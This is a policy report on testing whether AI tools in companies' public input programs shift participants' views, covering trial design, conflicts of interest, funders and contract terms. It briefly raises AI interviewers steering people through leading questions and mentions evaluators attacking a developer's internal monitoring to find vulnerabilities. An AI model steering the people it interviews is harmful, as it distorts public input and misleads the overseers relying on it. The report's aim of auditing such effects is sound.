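Companies that sponsor the same forum, as six did in November 2025, can split the cost of one trial, but that trial tests the platform's AI rather than the companies' own models. If three companies each want to test their own AI interviewer, they can share one AI-free arm. With 525 people per arm, they would need 2,100 people instead of the 3,150 required for three separate trials.

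Health researchers have used this design. In a trial by the American Institutes for Research (AIR), 1,338 people either took part in one of four kinds of deliberation or only read the materials (AIR, *Public Deliberation*). The reading group was the control for all four (Carman 2015, *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input*). The weakness is that a chance imbalance in the shared arm skews every comparison. If that arm happens to contain unusually cautious people, all three companies' models will appear to make people bolder.

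Human analysis of a subset is by far the cheapest option. For about $20,000, two people could code 1,000 of Claude's existing interviews and estimate, to within 3 percentage points, how often their categories differ from Claude's. At five minutes per request, OpenAI's staff could rank the replies to 400 requests for about $2,000. Companies have little excuse for skipping these checks, although neither would detect a leading question from an AI interviewer or a missing option in an AI-written list.

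### Would the money do more good by hearing more people?

Automation appeals to organisers because it could open deliberation to many more people. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points to technology as a promising way to expand participation at a lower cost. On this view, an AI-free arm means paying for the moderators that automation was supposed to replace.

At the $296 per person in the Kentucky proposal, $110,000 would pay for about 370 more participants. Adding them to a forum of 1,545 would reduce the margin of error on a yes-or-no question from about 2.5 to 2.2 percentage points. If AI shifts everyone's answers by 4 points, adding participants would not correct that shift. People in an AI-free arm would answer the same questions as other participants, and their views would count equally.

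The objection is stronger if the money goes to people whom the programs now miss. Under the Global Assembly's terms, $110,000 would pay for 31 people to take part for 80 hours each, with a device, an internet connection and an interpreter. Thirty-one people would barely affect an average, but they might raise problems that nobody with a good connection had thought of. A trial can't uncover those problems, so a company that has never heard from such people may reasonably fund their participation before it funds a trial.

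Whether an AI-free arm is worth its cost also depends on the program's size. A program with 200 participants would learn very little from splitting them, and should spend the money on recruitment and check its AI's coding by hand. With more than about 1,000 participants, sampling error is already small, so a few hundred more people of the same kind would add little. An AI-free arm is then usually a better use of the money, if the organisers can find enough moderators.

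## Who should pay for the comparison and who should run it?

The developer should pay most of the cost, but an outside team should design the trial, control the random draw and publish the results. Raising the roughly $110,000 for a forum is easier than getting permission to experiment inside a live program. Only the developer can give that permission.

### Who has a stake in the result

A developer has a conflict of interest in this comparison, even if it is honest, because it would gain from one of the results. It chooses the questions, countries and tools for its public input program. If people who took part without AI wanted something different, the company would have to explain why it had listened to those who used AI. If the two groups agreed, it could use the result in its advertising.

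OpenAI accepts the general point. In its account of external safety testing, OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

The public has doubts too. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government scored 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Asked what would keep AI development in humanity's interest, 29% put independent watchdogs with real power among their top three answers.

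These questions were about making decisions, so the answers don't show how many people would believe a company's trial. They suggest that handing the trial to a government agency would gain little trust, and that even independent experts would have to convince a sceptical majority. Anthropic published the 15% figure itself, which shows that a company can release an unflattering result, but that figure embarrasses the whole industry equally. A finding that Claude steers the people it interviews might be harder for Anthropic to publish, because it would embarrass only Anthropic.

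Partners also have a stake in the results. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped build the platform that an AI-free comparison group would test. Its *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised member companies insight into what users want from AI agents, greater user trust and better relations across the industry. Evidence that the platform's AI shifts opinions would make that offer less attractive.

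The Collective Intelligence Project lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Remesh among its partners. Its funders include Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The project has still published unwelcome findings, such as its warning about using language models as judges. Critics of the industry also have interests, since a researcher known for warning about manipulation benefits from finding it.

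Anyone who knows enough to run the trial will probably have some conflict of interest. Making sure that no single organisation controls every stage is more realistic than finding one with no conflicts.

Even a well-run trial can't settle whether a program deserves attention. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) covers why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned a project, how the deliberation worked and what came of the project. These questions are separate, so an AI-free comparison group could show that the public's answers were sound and the company could still ignore them, as OpenAI left itself free to do with its grant teams' results.

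### Five powers that can sit in different hands

| Power | How its holder could tilt the result | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hint that the next grant depends on this result | The developer, paying in advance |
| Design | Choose a weak replacement for the AI, or a generous equivalence margin | An outside research team, after consulting the developer |
| Assignment to arms | Put the keenest participants in one arm | Someone who works for neither the developer nor the platform |
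| Data access | Withhold the records that would reveal a fault | The outside team, under privacy rules |
| Publication | Delay or bury an unwelcome result | The outside team |

Control over the design can do the most damage while appearing reasonable. For example, a company could justify widening the equivalence margin from 0.3 to 0.6 points as a way to save money, since it would cut the number of people needed from about 1,950 per arm to about 490. But with enough participants, the company could then declare the arms equivalent even if AI shifted support by half a point.

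A company also needs protection from its critics. The 2023 forum asked about 36 proposals. If AI had no effect on any of them and answers to different proposals were unrelated, there would still be an 84% chance of at least one statistically significant difference between the arms. Anyone free to search the results would probably find a difference to publicize. Naming two or three main questions in advance protects both the company and its critics.

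The draw is easy to make tamper-proof. The organisers fix the list of participants and send the outside team a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The team then takes a starting number for the draw from a source that nobody involved controls, such as the next national lottery result. A published computer program uses the list and the number to split the participants into two arms. An auditor with the list can repeat the draw later and should get the same arms.

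Selective publication would mislead people even if every trial were run honestly. Suppose AI shifts support by 0.3 points. A trial as large as the 2023 forum would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time. If companies ran ten such trials and released only those without a significant difference, the public would see about five studies that all seemed reassuring.

### Meta has done something like this before

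During the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, the company replaced the feed-ranking algorithm with a newest-first feed for a random group of users, which was close to an AI-free arm inside a live product. The experiment lasted three months and covered more than 20,000 people on each platform. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found no significant effect on political polarisation, although people who got the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms.

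The project had strong safeguards. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems but couldn't block a finding. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the work and published his assessment of it.

In *Independence by permission* (*Science*, 2023), Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but advised against copying the arrangement. In Wagner's view, the outside academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. Only Meta's employees could work with the raw data. The academics depended on them to explain what the company recorded, and could hardly ask for information they didn't know existed. Meta's staff also influenced which parts of the work were done first.

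A later dispute shows why that matters. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ordinary algorithm while the experiment was running. The comparison group therefore used an unusual version of Facebook, with less news from untrustworthy sources. The random assignment was still sound, but the result may not apply to Facebook in a normal month.

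The same could happen in a public input program if Anthropic updated Claude halfway through a trial of its interviews. The AI-supported arm would then mix interviews by two versions of Claude. The outside team would need to know when the update happened, and ideally could ask Anthropic to delay it. Researchers who received only a cleaned dataset would also have had no reason to suspect a fault like the one that hid the Stanford platform's prompts.

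Wagner's role is worth copying. An observer working 20 days at $800 a day would add $16,000, or about 15%, to the cost of a forum trial.

### The record of company-funded drug trials

Medicine has much more experience of companies paying for tests of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

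On most standard measures, the sponsored studies were about as sound as the rest, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. More likely explanations include the choice of comparison treatment and outcomes, and decisions about what to publish. Companies may also invest in drugs that already look promising, which would explain some of the gap without any bias.

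Tests of equivalence deserve particular caution. In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored and almost always favor the industry sponsor*, Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015) found that of 57 industry-funded trials designed to show that a treatment was equivalent to another or no worse, 55 got the result the sponsor wanted.

An AI developer hoping to show that its tools leave opinions unchanged would be running that kind of trial. It could also choose a weak comparison, such as a polished briefing chatbot against a badly organised index. People might then learn more from the chatbot only because the index was poor. The outside team should therefore choose the AI-free replacement and test it on people who have no stake in the result.

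Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered before enrolling patients. Registration lets outsiders see when a result is missing, though a sponsor can still choose a convenient design. Whoever runs an AI-free arm could register it from the start in the public registries used for other social science experiments.

### What developers conceded in late 2026

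In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators study the safety of AI models, not public input, but their contracts show which terms developers are now willing to accept.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without a veto. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

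OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's first assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe those two assessors' terms in more detail.

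| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Openness about limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work | Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

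Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. An outside team that reported only to the staff running a public input program couldn't take its findings or complaints to a board committee.

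The OpenAI agreements disappointed some observers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but argues that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

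Anthropic's agreement has already been tested in a hard case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

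The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British office, refused in a letter of 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair argued in a reply the same day that a reason for not publishing something is no reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

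A public input trial should be easier to publish. Its main result is a few averages, such as support for a proposal in each arm, and a rival would learn almost nothing from them about how to train a model. A developer that can give six METR employees access to its internal tools has little reason to worry about publishing survey results.

### Who could pay

| Funder | Independence | Access to the live program | Global reach | Staying power |
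|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, paying a university | Weak unless the contract protects it | Full, if the developer agrees | Wherever the program already runs | Lasts as long as the company's interest |
| A pooled industry fund | Better, but all the members sell or use AI | Full in a shared forum, not in each company's own program | Depends on the members | Can survive one member leaving |
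| Foundations | Strong towards developers, though funders have views | None without a developer's consent | Possible, but expensive | One grant at a time |
| Public research funders or AI safety institutes | Fairly strong, though governments also court AI companies | By agreement, and companies can refuse | Mostly national | Several years, subject to politics |
| An international body | Potentially strong | None to begin with | The widest | Unknown until someone commits money |

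Having one developer pay would be the quickest option, because Meta and Stanford already work together. It would also be the easiest to end. A company that disliked the first result could decline to commission a second, and a university whose researchers depended on the contract would know that. It would help to pay another university to design the trial and analyse the data, while Stanford's lab continued to run the forum.

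AI companies could pay for the comparison through a pooled fund. The Industry-Wide Forum shows that competitors can share a program. A $110,000 trial split among its six member companies would cost each about $18,000. No single member could end the work by leaving, particularly if all had paid for three years in advance.

But pooling doesn't remove the members' shared interest, since all six would probably rather hear that AI does no harm to public input. The forum's member companies also didn't include Anthropic or OpenAI, whose programs rely much more heavily on language models. A fund without them could test the automated moderator repeatedly and never examine an AI interviewer. Ideally the members would pay into the fund but have no vote on which researchers it hires or which tools those researchers test.

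A foundation could already pay for a study of AI interviewers similar to *DeliberationBench*, which outside researchers ran with support from the Future of Life Foundation, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Cosmos Institute and the free-speech group FIRE. The researchers reused questions from Meta's forum but recruited their own participants, so they didn't need a developer's permission to experiment. They also published their data and code.

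Such a study has to imitate the program, though. Outsiders can't randomly assign the people Meta invites to a forum, or the Claude users who accept an interview. They may not know the instructions the company gives its interviewer, and they can't see the briefing chatbot as participants see it. They also can't have staff sort the original answers again unless the company releases them. If their study found a large effect, the company could reply that its real program works differently, and outsiders couldn't check.

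Outsiders with access can find things that insiders have missed. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside studies are still a useful check on studies from inside. Foundations could pay for the observer too.

**Public funders and safety institutes.** Research councils already use outside reviewers to assess proposals, and their grants normally last several years. AI safety institutes know the developers better. The British institute has studied how people use AI as well as the models themselves, and it has some experience of comparing AI with an ordinary alternative. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it found that talking to a conversational AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

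Cooperation with the institute is voluntary, however, so a company can withhold a public forum from it, just as it can withhold a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing in September 2026. By December the British government said that it had a strong relationship with the company and that testing of the most capable models before release was continuing, according to *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question and answer in Parliament.

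Public funders can have conflicts of interest too. The chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research, took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to stay on at the agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect the agency's independence. Any public funder of a trial should publish its officials' links to developers and bar officials who have them from the funding decision.

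**An international body.** Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five ways to involve people around the world in AI governance, including an independent global assembly. A body that ran its own assembly could include an AI-free arm without asking any company. But it would be testing only the AI used in that assembly, and would still need permission to study Claude's interviews or Meta's forums. Setting up such a body could also take years, while developers replace their models every few months.

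Combining these options is more promising than using any one of them. Developers would pay into a shared fund and open their programs. A panel with no industry members would choose the research team. Foundations would pay for an observer and outside replications, and a safety institute could hold any confidential material. While the fund was being set up, a single developer could start with a university and the same contract.

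### Why developers want to keep control

Privacy is the most serious reason. People can bring up health problems, family disputes and political views in an interview with Claude, and they may not expect a university to read the transcript. In a language with only 40 participants, a few personal details could identify someone even without a name.

This justifies careful handling but not excluding outsiders. A new trial can ask participants to consent to sharing their data with a named research team. Most of the analysis needs only each participant's trial arm, language and ratings. When researchers do need transcripts, they can read them on the company's equipment and take away only checked totals. OpenAI already provides on-site devices for Transluce's staff. The outside team should still hold its own copy of the ratings so the company can't cut off the analysis.

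Developers also worry about revealing secrets. A forum on future glasses may describe features that a company hasn't announced, and an AI interviewer's instructions may show rivals how to build their own. White's letter makes the general case for secrecy, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. That paper is about the risk of losing control of AI, where the evidence is far more sensitive. Its argument applies more easily to a survey experiment, whose methods other researchers can repeat if the organisers publish them. A company could show the research team an unannounced feature under a confidentiality agreement and let the team publish the results after the launch, or on a fixed date if there is no launch.

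Speed is another concern, because Claude's interviews took one week and a university ethics board can take much longer to approve a study. A standing protocol would save most of that time. The board would approve the study arms, consent form and privacy rules once, and after that the researchers would submit only the new topic and questions. The company also wouldn't have to delay a product until the analysis was finished, as long as it described its own findings as provisional.

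The developer must still be able to switch off its chatbot if it starts giving dangerous advice during a forum. The outside team should learn of any shutdown at once and keep everyone in the arm the draw assigned them to.

### The contract

Money and access give a developer its leverage mainly before the trial starts, so the researchers should settle these terms before they accept either:

1. The team publishes the results whatever they are, within six months of the final survey. The developer gets 30 days to comment and can't extend them.
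2. Before the first invitation goes out, the team registers the main questions, the replacement for the AI, the sample size and the equivalence margin.
3. The developer may redact only personal data, security details and product secrets defined in the contract. It may never redact the number of people in each arm, the dropout rates or the main results.
4. The team may describe every redaction, refused request and delay, and explain how each affected its conclusions.
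5. Someone outside the company and the platform carries out the draw.
6. The team receives records of what participants saw on their screens, the AI's version and instructions, and any changes during the trial.
7. The developer pays the full amount in advance to the university or fund, with no refund if it dislikes the result or cancels the program.
8. Researchers hold no shares in the developer, disclose any other work for it, and agree not to take a job there for a year after publication.
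9. Disputes go to a named person or committee outside the team that runs the public input program.

The first two terms matter most. If a developer refuses either, the researchers would do better to turn down the money and run a smaller independent study, where they can at least publish what they find.
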